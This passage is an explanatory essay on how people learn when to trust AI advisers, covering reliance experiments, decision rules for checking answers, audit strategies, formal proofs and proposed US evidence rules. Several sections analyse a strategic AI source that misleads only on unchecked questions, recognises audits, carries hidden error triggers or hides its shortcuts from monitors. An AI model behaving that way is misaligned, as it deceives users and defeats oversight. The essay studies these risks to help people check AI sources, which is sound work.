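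In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested panels of AI advisers on 348 people, who made predictions such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each adviser was right 70% of the time. People did better with three advisers than with one, but five gave no further improvement. They relied too much on the panel when its members largely agreed, and a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform. Wide disagreement confused them. The advisers were simple statistical programs with explanations written by GPT-4o, so people might respond differently to full chatbots.

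### Choosing a second source

A second source is worth having if it draws on different evidence, learned from different places, and has no reason to report the same falsehood. If two drug-blind assistants learned about medicines from the same faulty website, they will confirm each other's mistakes. When a user seeks a second opinion on the agreeing assistant's answer, the second assistant may also echo his view if he reveals it. Two self-serving assistants in different shops can recommend the same hearing aid without colluding if the same manufacturer pays both shops. The recommendation would be much better evidence if it came from a rival manufacturer's assistant.

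| Second source | Errors it can expose | Errors it may share |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, asked again | Slips that change from one attempt to the next | Anything the model has learned wrongly, and any aim it serves |
| Another model | Errors peculiar to the first model | Mistakes in common training text, and responses to the same wording |
| A person who has not seen the answer | Many errors peculiar to models | Common misconceptions, and errors from any model the person has consulted |

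A less accurate model can be a useful check if it errs on different questions. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the errors of leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open models, which were right about 66% of the time. By the same calculation as before, if one of these small models agreed with a leading model, a user's confidence in the leading model's verdict would rise from 92% to about 94%, almost as much as if another leading model agreed. But if the small model disagreed, confidence would fall only to about 87%, so the user would still go with the leading model.

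People are probably more independent of models than models are of one another. LeGris and colleagues found that the puzzles that were hard for people differed more from those that were hard for models than the hard puzzles differed from one model to another. Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to four to six independent judges, and nine models to two or three. That comparison favours people, because the same people supplied the correct answers and the estimate did not account for any tendency of particular individuals to make the same mistakes.

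Suppose a friend is right 75% of the time and errs independently of a model that is right 90% of the time. If the friend agrees with the model, the odds that they are right are 9 × 3 = 27 to 1, a probability of 96.4%. A second model that is also right 90% of the time would help less than the friend if it shared most of the first model's errors. A pharmacist who looks up a drug interaction would help more than the friend, because she is more accurate and uses different evidence. The patient should ask her about the two drugs before telling her what the model said, and ask where she looked.

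## How well people learn when to trust a model

A patient who checks a model's answers about drugs with a pharmacist also learns about the model. After enough checks, he may know which of its answers he can trust without asking the pharmacist. Researchers have tested whether people learn this way by giving them AI advisers that fail at a set rate or in set situations.

### Five conversations with an adviser

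In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people discussed factual questions with an adviser. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, most of them about physics or probability, and said how confident they were. They then had five short text conversations, each about one of those questions, and could change their answer afterwards.

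In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. During the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer, and a mixed one did each half the time. In the fifth conversation the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often people then switched to its answer.

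| Experiment | Participant's view on the last question | Told the right answers? | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (123 students) | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second (128 students) | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third | Sure, and right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Third | Sure, and right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

People who learned the right answer after each conversation trusted the helpful adviser far more than the unhelpful one. Without that feedback, an adviser's record made no detectable difference to people's trust, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The third experiment is the best evidence that feedback was the cause, because it randomly assigned which students received feedback.

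Even with feedback, people learned less than they could have. If someone starts with the tally used earlier, two right answers and one wrong, and then sees four wrong answers, he should think the adviser only 29% likely to be right next time. So on a two-option question he has no opinion on, he should pick the opposite of its recommendation. In the first experiment, 61% of people in roughly this position switched to the adviser's answer.

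In the third experiment, the adviser's last answer was always wrong, even when its previous four had been right. The 67% who followed a previously reliable adviser therefore gave up a right answer that they had typically been about 95% sure of. Without feedback, only 38% did. Feedback made people harder to mislead if the adviser had always been wrong until then, but easier to mislead if it had always been right.

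The choice of questions partly explains why nobody learned without feedback. For the first four conversations, Jones and colleagues picked two questions that the participant had confidently answered correctly and two that they had confidently answered incorrectly. Helpful and unhelpful advisers therefore each agreed with the participant twice, and a participant who judged them by their own beliefs would have found them equally good. Outside the laboratory, people's confident beliefs are probably right more than half the time, so an adviser's agreement with those beliefs is better evidence that it is helpful.

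Participants resisted some of the false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when people without feedback disagreed with the adviser, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% of the time if it was false. But those who had rejected several false answers did not come to distrust the adviser, and in the last conversation it persuaded them as often as the helpful adviser persuaded others.

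The students earned nothing extra for being right and were not allowed to look anything up. The model they talked to had been instructed to persuade them, and a model that errs by accident may be less persuasive. People with money or health at stake would probably check more if they had a source to check against.

### Trust before there is a record

The fourth experiment compared advice from a model with advice from people. The 263 participants, recruited online, discussed the questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, who had the same instructions as the model to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone received feedback. Over all five conversations, people ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, they ended up with the model's answer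 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time.

Participants did not know whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Nearly everyone who talked to the model guessed correctly, but people with a human adviser were about evenly split on whether it was an AI, and they followed its advice about equally often whichever they believed. The model's advantage therefore probably came from what it wrote, not from a belief that AI is reliable. Some of that advantage was deserved, because the human advisers had no special knowledge and, even when arguing for the right answer, said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. An expert adviser, such as a physicist, might have done better against GPT-5.

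A good record made people more likely to switch to an adviser's answer only when the adviser was a model. By the last conversation, people switched to the model's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which is not a significant difference.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in models starts high and is lost rather than gained. The first claim is well supported, but the second seems too strong. In the fourth experiment, agreement with the helpful model rose only from 83% to 90%, which was not significant. But most of the first-conversation answers were true, while only half of the last ones were. A fairer comparison gives a rise from 74% to 90%, which chance would produce about 4% of the time. The gap between 67% and 38% in the third experiment also suggests that people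 trust a model more once they know it has been right.

People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate answers at the start but were no harder to persuade. In the first three experiments, people who said they enjoy thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, even when it appeared in the adviser's first message, but it was not randomly assigned, so it may not have been the cause.

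### One impression for many subjects

A user who learns that a model is good at one task still has to decide what to expect of it on others. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked through three tasks with what seemed to be a single AI assistant. Its scripted answers were right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and the order of the tasks varied. In each round, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, saw the right answer, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

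People carried their impressions from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated the assistant at the end of one task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next (about 4 in a simpler analysis). Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, since the tasks were unrelated. That standard is too strict for ordinary use, where success on one subject can be some evidence about another, but in this experiment people who had just seen the assistant do well on pictures expected too much of it on grammar.

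Within each task, people's beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. To calculate the required change, the researchers asked people beforehand how one right or one wrong answer would change their minds, and inferred from this how much evidence their starting belief was worth. For example, a user whose starting belief is worth two right answers and one wrong should drop from 67% to 50% confidence after another wrong answer, but would drop only to about 58% if he moved half as far. People's decisions to use the assistant then followed their updated beliefs.

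An older study found similar patterns in people's expectations across subjects. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either an AI system or another person. Those who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12 on average, and another person to beat them by 0.8.

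The rest saw the true scores after every set. Their estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that, without reaching the AI's true score on each subject. People expected an AI's scores on different subjects to rise and fall together much more than a person's. After one round with a weak AI, they lowered their estimates by similar amounts for all four subjects, even though they had been underestimating it on maths and video games. They had begun to notice its strengths and weaknesses, but they still relied too much on its average score when estimating each subject.

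Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether people's reliance on a model depends on which tasks it gets wrong. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written requests. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a prize of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. A random price decided whether they could buy that chance, so they had no reason to bid less than they thought it was worth.

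Average bids were 27 cents after participants saw one error in ten examples, 24 after three and 21 after five. Risk-neutral participants who expected the success rate they had just seen would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. The low bids are hard to interpret, because participants had to write their own requests and may have disliked gambling. More strikingly, bids fell by only 6 cents as the error rate rose from 10% to 50%. Ten examples are not much evidence, but even someone who started as if they had already seen two right answers and one wrong would have lowered their bid by about 15 cents.

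The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, because a person who can draw a complex diagram can also draw a simple one. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, not a significant difference. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind unhumanlike errors if the pattern is clear. The pattern was about equally clear in both cases in their experiment, since the errors fell at one end of the range of difficulty and the diagrams appeared roughly in that order. Real models' errors seldom follow such a clear pattern, and people may tolerate them less.

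### Patterns simple enough to learn

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which Mechanical Turk workers saw boxes of different shapes, colours and sizes move along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin said whether each one was defective. A worker could accept Marvin's verdict, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the answer computed, which earned nothing. Accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The true answers were random, so workers could not get better at judging the boxes themselves and could learn only the pattern of Marvin's errors.

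Marvin's errors followed a rule, such as failing on every small circle. One worker learned this rule gradually. She first stopped accepting its verdicts on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to reject those too. She later made a mistake on another small red one, and only then began to treat all small circles alike. Most of her mistakes came before the 45th box.

Workers scored lower when the rule had two parts, such as red squares and small circles. They also did worse when the boxes had more visible features, which roughly fits Gans's model of learning. When Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the boxes covered by the rule, workers still improved with practice, though more slowly. But when it failed on 85% of those boxes and also on 15% of the others, workers made the right choice only about half the time and hardly improved.

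They also had less to gain from learning in that last case, because accepting a verdict on a box outside the rule was worth only 1 cent on average instead of 4. Each version of the game had 25 workers, and Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude careless workers, which probably makes people look like better learners than they are. Still, the result is discouraging for users of language models, which rarely fail on every task of one kind and no others.

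People who understand a model's weak spots can sometimes keep it from failing. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, had people play a small scenario in the strategy game StarCraft II with AI helpers that failed in set situations, affecting about a third of the attacks. One helper stopped fighting whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players who understood this used their own soldiers to lure enemies out of that corner so that the helper kept fighting.

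In one study, players mostly learned when to trust an AI helper after a guided session with a system that explained the helper's actions. There was no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. On their own, some players decided that the AI was terrible and avoided it. Others treated it as a person and said, for example, that it was scared of the big enemies. A few understood the correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way.

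These players had spent 50 to 100 hours on StarCraft II, and their experience of its usual computer opponents may have misled them. Chatbot users also bring expectations, mostly from talking to people, and the actual patterns in a model's errors can be just as strange. For example, some models have trouble with odd-numbered lists.

### When the model changes

An update can make a model more accurate and still leave its user worse off. Suppose a doctor uses an AI that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. It is wrong about 50 patients in 1,000, none of them elderly, so she accepts its predictions for elderly patients and checks the rest, catching all the errors. A new version is wrong about only 20 patients in 1,000, but all of them are elderly. If she keeps accepting its predictions for elderly patients, she will miss all 20 errors, whereas she missed none before.

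This example adapts one from *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), which tested the effect with the same assembly-line game. Halfway through 150 boxes, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the new errors were a subset of the old ones. For example, if Marvin had failed on all blue squares, it now failed only on small blue squares. These workers' scores improved. Other workers got a version that was also 85% accurate but failed on some boxes Marvin used to get right, and they scored lower than workers whose Marvin had not changed. Workers had only 75 boxes to learn the new rule, so this version might have helped them in a longer game.

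Ordinary training does little to prevent an updated model from making new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained simple prediction programs on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. The second version was always better overall, but it kept only 40% to 76% of the first version's right answers. Penalizing new errors during training preserved more of those right answers, at first with little loss of accuracy. Developers of language models make smaller changes than this between versions, and a user may still not know that anything has changed.

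OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before the fourth experiment, so Jones and colleagues replaced it with GPT-5. Across all the experiments, models openly abandoned their position in 8% of conversations where they were arguing for a false answer, but in only one of 1,467 where they were arguing for a true one. A user who noticed this could have treated a reversal as almost conclusive evidence that the first answer was wrong. GPT-5 never abandoned its position in 702 conversations, so its consistency would not have helped the user tell true answers from false ones.

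### Errors that leave little to learn from

People in these experiments learned best when they found out straight away that an answer was wrong, saw errors often, could describe the pattern in a few words, and used the same model throughout. A pharmacist who used the drug-blind assistant every day would have all of these advantages, but a patient who asked it about one interaction a year would have almost none.

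The agreeing assistant makes errors often enough, and in a simple enough pattern, for a user to learn when to distrust it. But he is least likely to check those errors, because they confirm what he already thinks. He could use the assistant for years without the feedback that Jones and colleagues gave after every conversation.

Errors with rare triggers are also too infrequent for people to learn much from them. The faulty advisers in these experiments were generally wrong at least one time in ten, which made them easier to learn about than a model with an occasional hidden fault. Suppose a user asks a model ten questions a day, checks one answer in 20, and gets a triggered wrong answer once in 1,000 questions. He will receive three or four such answers a year and catch one about every five and a half years. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model several times. Catching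 one error also wouldn't reveal the trigger, which may be a word in the developer's instructions that the user never sees. Months of use would teach people more about common errors than a one-hour experiment would, but hardly more about errors like these.

A strategic source can take away all four advantages. It can confine its misleading answers to questions the user can't check, keep them rare, change their pattern once he catches on, and use what he has learned against him. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 24 people had an adviser that gave four right answers, each confirmed by feedback, and then argued for a wrong one. All but one of the participants switched to the wrong answer.

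Discovering the error may not be enough either, because the user also has to work out why it happened. People in that experiment who had the unhelpful adviser rated two explanations for its false statements on a scale of 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). They gave 5.7 to honest mistakes and 5.9 to someone having told it to mislead them, although the second explanation was the true one. A customer who thinks a bad hearing-aid recommendation was a mistake might ask the shop's assistant to try again, and it would recommend the same brand.

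## Choosing when to accept, check or refuse a statement

Someone who believes a model's answer is 90% likely to be right still has to decide whether to act on it, check it first or ignore it. A 90% chance is plenty for choosing a film but far too low for combining two medicines.

### The rule and an example

Suppose a statement is true with probability *p*. Acting on it brings a gain *G* if it is true and a loss *L* if it is false, and checking it costs *c*. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a check always reveals the truth and that refusing the statement (not acting on it) brings neither gain nor loss. The average results are

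accept: pG − (1 − p)L

check, then act only if it is true: pG − c

refuse: 0.

Checking is better than refusing if *p* is above *c*/*G*. Accepting is better than checking if the average loss from false statements, (1 − *p*)*L*, is less than the cost of the check, so *p* must be above 1 − *c*/*L*. If no check is possible, the user should accept if *p* is above *L*/(*G* + *L*) and refuse otherwise.

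Suppose a user gains 1 point by accepting a true statement, loses 20 by accepting a false one, and loses 0.5 by checking. The user should refuse statements that are less than 50% likely to be true, accept those that are more than 97.5% likely, and check the ones in between. If checking isn't possible, the user should accept only statements that are more than 95.2% likely to be true.

A source with 10% random error falls in the middle range. Believing it every time is worth −1.1 per question (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20), which is worse than ignoring it. Checking every answer is worth 0.4 per question (0.9 − 0.5).

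Knowing where a source's errors lie can be worth far more than reducing their number. Suppose that another source also errs on 10% of questions, but all its errors lie in a known tenth of the questions. The user can refuse its answers there and accept the rest without checking, which is worth 0.9 per question. Halving the first source's errors would raise its value only from 0.4 to 0.45. The first source would have to err on fewer than one question in 200 to be worth 0.9 without checks.

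With the same payoffs, a user who knows the pattern of errors gets these values from the four assistants. A user who knows only that each assistant is right 90% of the time would check every statement and get 0.4 from any of them.

| Assistant | Best policy | Value per question |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Check every answer | 0.40 |
| Drug-blind | Refuse answers on drug interactions, accept the rest | 0.90 |
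| Agreeing | Check after stating a view, accept the rest | 0.75 |
| Self-serving | Refuse recommendations of the brand, accept the rest | 0.85 |

A user of the agreeing assistant could get the full 1.0 by never stating a view. The figure for the self-serving assistant holds only until that assistant changes its approach.

In his model, Gans similarly finds that knowing where an AI errs becomes more valuable as the AI gets more accurate, but only while it is too inaccurate to use blindly. In the example here, that knowledge is worth 0.5 per question while the overall error rate is between 2.5% and 10%, but only 0.2 when the rate is 1%.

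Real error patterns are less tidy. If the second source also erred on 2% of questions outside the bad tenth, while its overall error rate stayed at 10%, its value would drop from 0.9 to 0.52. Checks also miss errors. If a check missed a fifth of the first source's false answers, checking would be worth nothing, because the average loss from the missed errors would be 0.4. A check that consisted of asking a similar model could easily miss that many.

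Sometimes it is easier to reduce the loss from a wrong answer than to check the answer. If a shop takes back hearing aids within a month, a customer who follows a bad recommendation might lose 2 instead of 20. If a right answer is worth 1, accepting answers that are right 90% of the time is then worth an average of 0.7 per question, which is more than checking them all would be worth.

### Auditing a source that may mislead

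Checking answers doesn't prevent random errors, but a strategic source may change what it says if it expects to be checked. Tax authorities rely on this when they inspect a small share of returns.

Let *g* be what the source gains by an undetected falsehood and *s* what it loses when caught. If the user audits a random share *a* of its statements, and an audit always exposes a falsehood before the source profits from it, then misleading him earns the source on average

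(1 − a)g − as.

The assistant's expected gain from a bad recommendation is zero or less if the audit rate *a* is at least *g*/(*g* + *s*), where *g* is its gain if not caught and *s* is its loss if caught. If it would gain £50 or lose £450, the user needs to audit at least 10% of its recommendations. Each check reduces the user's payoff by 0.5, so auditing 10% reduces it by an average of 0.05 per question. If the assistant is otherwise always right, the user gets 0.95 per question, compared with 0.5 if he checked everything.

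Audits that come too late to take back the £50 have to be slightly more frequent, with a threshold of *g*/*s*, or about 11%. If the source loses less when caught than it has already gained, even auditing every statement will not deter it.

The user also has to keep auditing after a long run of honest answers, even though it then seems a waste of money. If he instead decides each time whether a check is worthwhile, the source misleads him in equilibrium on 2.5% of questions, just often enough that checking and accepting are equally good for him. He then gets 0.475 per question, half of what he would get by committing to the 10% audit rate.

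### What a model could lose

A human adviser who misleads a client can lose their job, licence or reputation. A model has no salary to lose, but if a shop set up its assistant to sell one brand and the assistant misleads customers, the shop can be fined or lose business. That gives the shop a reason to change the assistant.

That penalty can be large, because one exposed falsehood discredits every copy of the assistant. If it gives the same bad recommendation to 3,000 customers, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of checking it, there is about a 95% chance that at least one finds out. But this can deter the shop only if that customer tells other people and they believe the report.

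Penalties for a company work less well if the model's aim arose in training and the company doesn't know about it. The developer could withdraw or retrain the model, but that threat deters the model only if it acts as though being changed would set back its aim. Marchal and colleagues suggest reducing an AI agent's reward during training if it achieves its goal by misleading a person or another agent. This doesn't depend on the model responding to threats, because training directly makes the penalised behaviour less common.

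Training can penalise only the falsehoods that someone detects, so it may also teach a model to mislead in ways that auditors miss. When Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts less often but apparently took more of them.

Audits also lose their force if the source can tell which statements the user will audit, because it can be honest about those and mislead him about the rest. Let *t* be the audit rate that would deter a source with no such ability. If the source recognises a share *d* of the audits and never mistakes an ordinary question for one, the rate has to be at least

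t / [1 − d(1 − t)].

With a *t* of 10%, this is 18% if the source recognises half of the audits and 53% if it recognises nine in ten. If it recognises all of them, the user has to check everything.

Checking a source's answers only after it has given them removes most of the clues about which answers will be checked, but the source may still be able to tell which of its claims nobody can check.

### Ranking claims by how far anyone can check them

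The table ranks claims by how far a user can check them without trusting the source.

| Kind of claim | How to check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Run a proof checker | Whether it proves the right theorem |
| Tested code | Run the program | Inputs that nobody tried |
| Claim with a cited document | Read the document | Whether the document is right, and what the source left out |
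| Forecast | Wait for the outcome | What to do before then |
| Judgement | Check the facts behind it | How much weight each fact deserves |
| Statement about itself | Compare it with logs and behaviour | Most of what happens inside the model |

The ranking doesn't show how likely the claims are to be true. For example, a model's forecast of tomorrow's sunrise is more likely to be right than much of the code it writes. The ranking matters most when the source's reliability is unknown or the source may be strategic, because a good check works whatever the source's aims.

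### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof is written in a language so precise that a program can check every step. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in such a proof, because the checker will reject it and make the model try again. The checker is a small, verified program, so an invalid proof is very unlikely to get past it.

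This fits the decision rule. If running the checker lowers the payoff by 0.01 instead of 0.5, and the other payoffs stay the same, any proof with more than a 1% chance of being valid is worth checking. Accepting a proof unchecked makes sense only above 99.95%. So a model that fails 49 times in 50 can still be useful for writing proofs, though nobody should accept them unchecked.

Proving that software is free of certain faults used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs cover the compiled code, which is what a computer runs. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that they total 180 million lines. No person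 could read that much, but a proof checker can check the proofs instead.

The main thing people still have to trust is the statement that Claude proved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains its limits. The proofs cover whether a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, so a library that displayed every photograph upside down could still pass. They apply only to 239 specified ways of running the libraries' code and to inputs under 64 megabytes. They also rely on a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system, and wouldn't apply to a real processor that behaved differently from the model.

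In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a project in which Anthropic's Boris Cherny had a model translate a program into formal languages. The project produced 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, consider this an excellent way to find bugs but don't think it shows that the program is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about such proofs but says that hearing a system is "formally verified" doesn't give him much confidence in it, because people use the phrase for many different things.

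After a computer has checked a proof, how much a reader must still take on trust depends on how hard the theorem is to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. But the theorem takes only one line to state: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A mathematician can quickly confirm that the computer checked this statement and not a weaker one. A statement about software also has to describe what the program should do and the machine it runs on, which is much harder to get right.

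A strategic source can't get a false theorem past a sound checker, but it can prove an unhelpful one. Suppose a model writes a program to sort a list of names and proves that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name meets this requirement, since an empty list is never out of order. So someone other than the model has to read the theorem, and preferably write it.

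### Claims that are harder to check

Running a program can reveal errors, but success on a thousand inputs is little evidence that it will work on inputs of a different kind. If a model wrote both the program and its tests, the tests may leave out the cases that the program gets wrong.

Readers can look up a cited document to see whether it exists and supports the claim. Doing so would have exposed the cases that ChatGPT invented and two American lawyers relied on. It would not have revealed any real cases that went against the lawyers, so citations offer less protection against a source that selects its evidence.

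A user can check a forecast only after the event, which is often too late for the decision that depended on it. The source's record on similar forecasts can help the user decide whether to trust this one, provided nothing would lead the source to treat it differently. With a judgement, such as whether a contract is fair, the user can check what the contract says but may never find an agreed answer about whether it is fair.

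Statements about the model itself come last because the user usually has nothing to compare them with. One exception is when a model says it searched a database, which a log can confirm or disprove. But if the model says it has no preference for a brand, the user can only watch what it recommends.

### Proposals for trustworthy AI sources

Better records would move some claims up this ranking. Marchal and colleagues want AI agents to provide an audit trail on request, showing what evidence they used, how they weighed conflicting evidence, and what would make their conclusions wrong. A user who knows what would refute a claim can look for that, which is usually less work than investigating the whole subject.

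They also propose that agents carry hard-to-forge credentials listing their owner, model version and main training data. Agents would sign the material they pass on and keep standard logs of what they asked one another. If two trustworthy agents disagreed, a third could examine the logs and decide between them.

An agent would have to meet an agreed standard of competence in a field such as medicine before working in it. Developers would publicly record important updates and retract false outputs. Libraries and universities would maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of material that people have vetted.

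These proposals are untested, and they would help with some errors more than others. With a version number, a user could tell whether an old test result still applied. A vetted collection would give testers answers that did not come from another model. However, a signature proves only who made a statement, so the drug-blind assistant could sign its false answers as easily as its true ones. An agent settling a disagreement may make the same mistakes as one of the parties.

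Marchal and colleagues also acknowledge that people may skip a long explanation or trust it too much, that the model's account of its reasoning may be unfaithful, and that records of who wrote what can help governments or companies spy on people. The most useful audit trail would probably be short and point to things outside the model, such as a page in a document.

### Machine evidence in American courts

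Judges have to make a similar decision when someone offers a machine's output as evidence. Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert's testimony must rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. This rule covers an expert who uses AI, but it doesn't clearly cover AI output offered without an expert, such as a face-recognition match presented by someone who ran the software but doesn't know how it works.

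A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* quotes the version released for public comment in August 2025, which applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" but exempted simple scientific instruments. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and they disagreed about whether an expert should always have to vouch for the output.

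The committee responsible for the rule decided in May 2026 not to advance it for now. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised draft limited to artificial intelligence. The draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

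Under the draft's explanatory note, judges would consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case. This in effect requires local reliability, and would exclude the drug-blind assistant's opinion on a drug interaction. Judges would also consider whether independent evaluators have tested the system and whether others can reproduce its output, which offers some protection against a strategic source.

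A jury can watch a lawyer cross-examine a human expert, but not an AI system. Furman regards this as a real concern, and the note suggests that judges warn juries not to assume that machine output is reliable. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure would be a poor substitute for cross-examination, since models sometimes abandon correct answers under pressure. But if the same version is still available, the other side could rerun the system many times with details changed, which nobody can do with a human witness.

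The law professor Jeffrey Bellin prefers to treat an AI system's statement like a person's statement outside court. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives his example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. No current rule squarely prevents this, whereas the hearsay rule would generally prevent the officer from repeating what a bystander said. Bellin would extend that rule and its exceptions to AI. The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination.

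The dispute resembles the philosophical one over whether a model's output is testimony or an instrument reading. Rule 707 has a practical advantage because it directly addresses how reliable the system is on the matter at hand.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 may never take effect. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association considers it redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. The rules committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, as LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* explains. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching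 toward mothballing" the project.

### Whether checking defeats the purpose of testimony

People rely on testimony so that they don't have to investigate everything themselves. A user who has to check everything a model tells him might as well find it out without the model.

The objection is right if checking an answer takes as much work as finding it. Suppose a correct answer is still worth 1 to the user, and the effort of finding it himself subtracts 0.5. He then gets 0.5 per question without the model. He would get 0.4 by checking the answers of a source that errs at random on 10% of questions and discarding the false ones.

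Checking an answer often takes much less time than finding it. A user may need a day to find the right court case but only a minute to confirm that it exists and that the model describes it accurately. Proofs are an extreme example, since a computer can check one that took people years to find. In such cases, even a user who checks everything gains a lot from the model.

Under the decision rule, the user accepts an answer without checking it when he has good evidence that errors of that kind are rare enough for the stakes. A gardener can accept the drug-blind assistant's advice on roses, and a customer can rely on random audits if the shop has enough to lose.

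Users can also share the work of checking. If 1,000 people receive the same answer and split a check that takes 0.5 units of effort, each contributes 0.0005 units. They still depend on testimony, but it comes from whoever did the checking rather than from the model.
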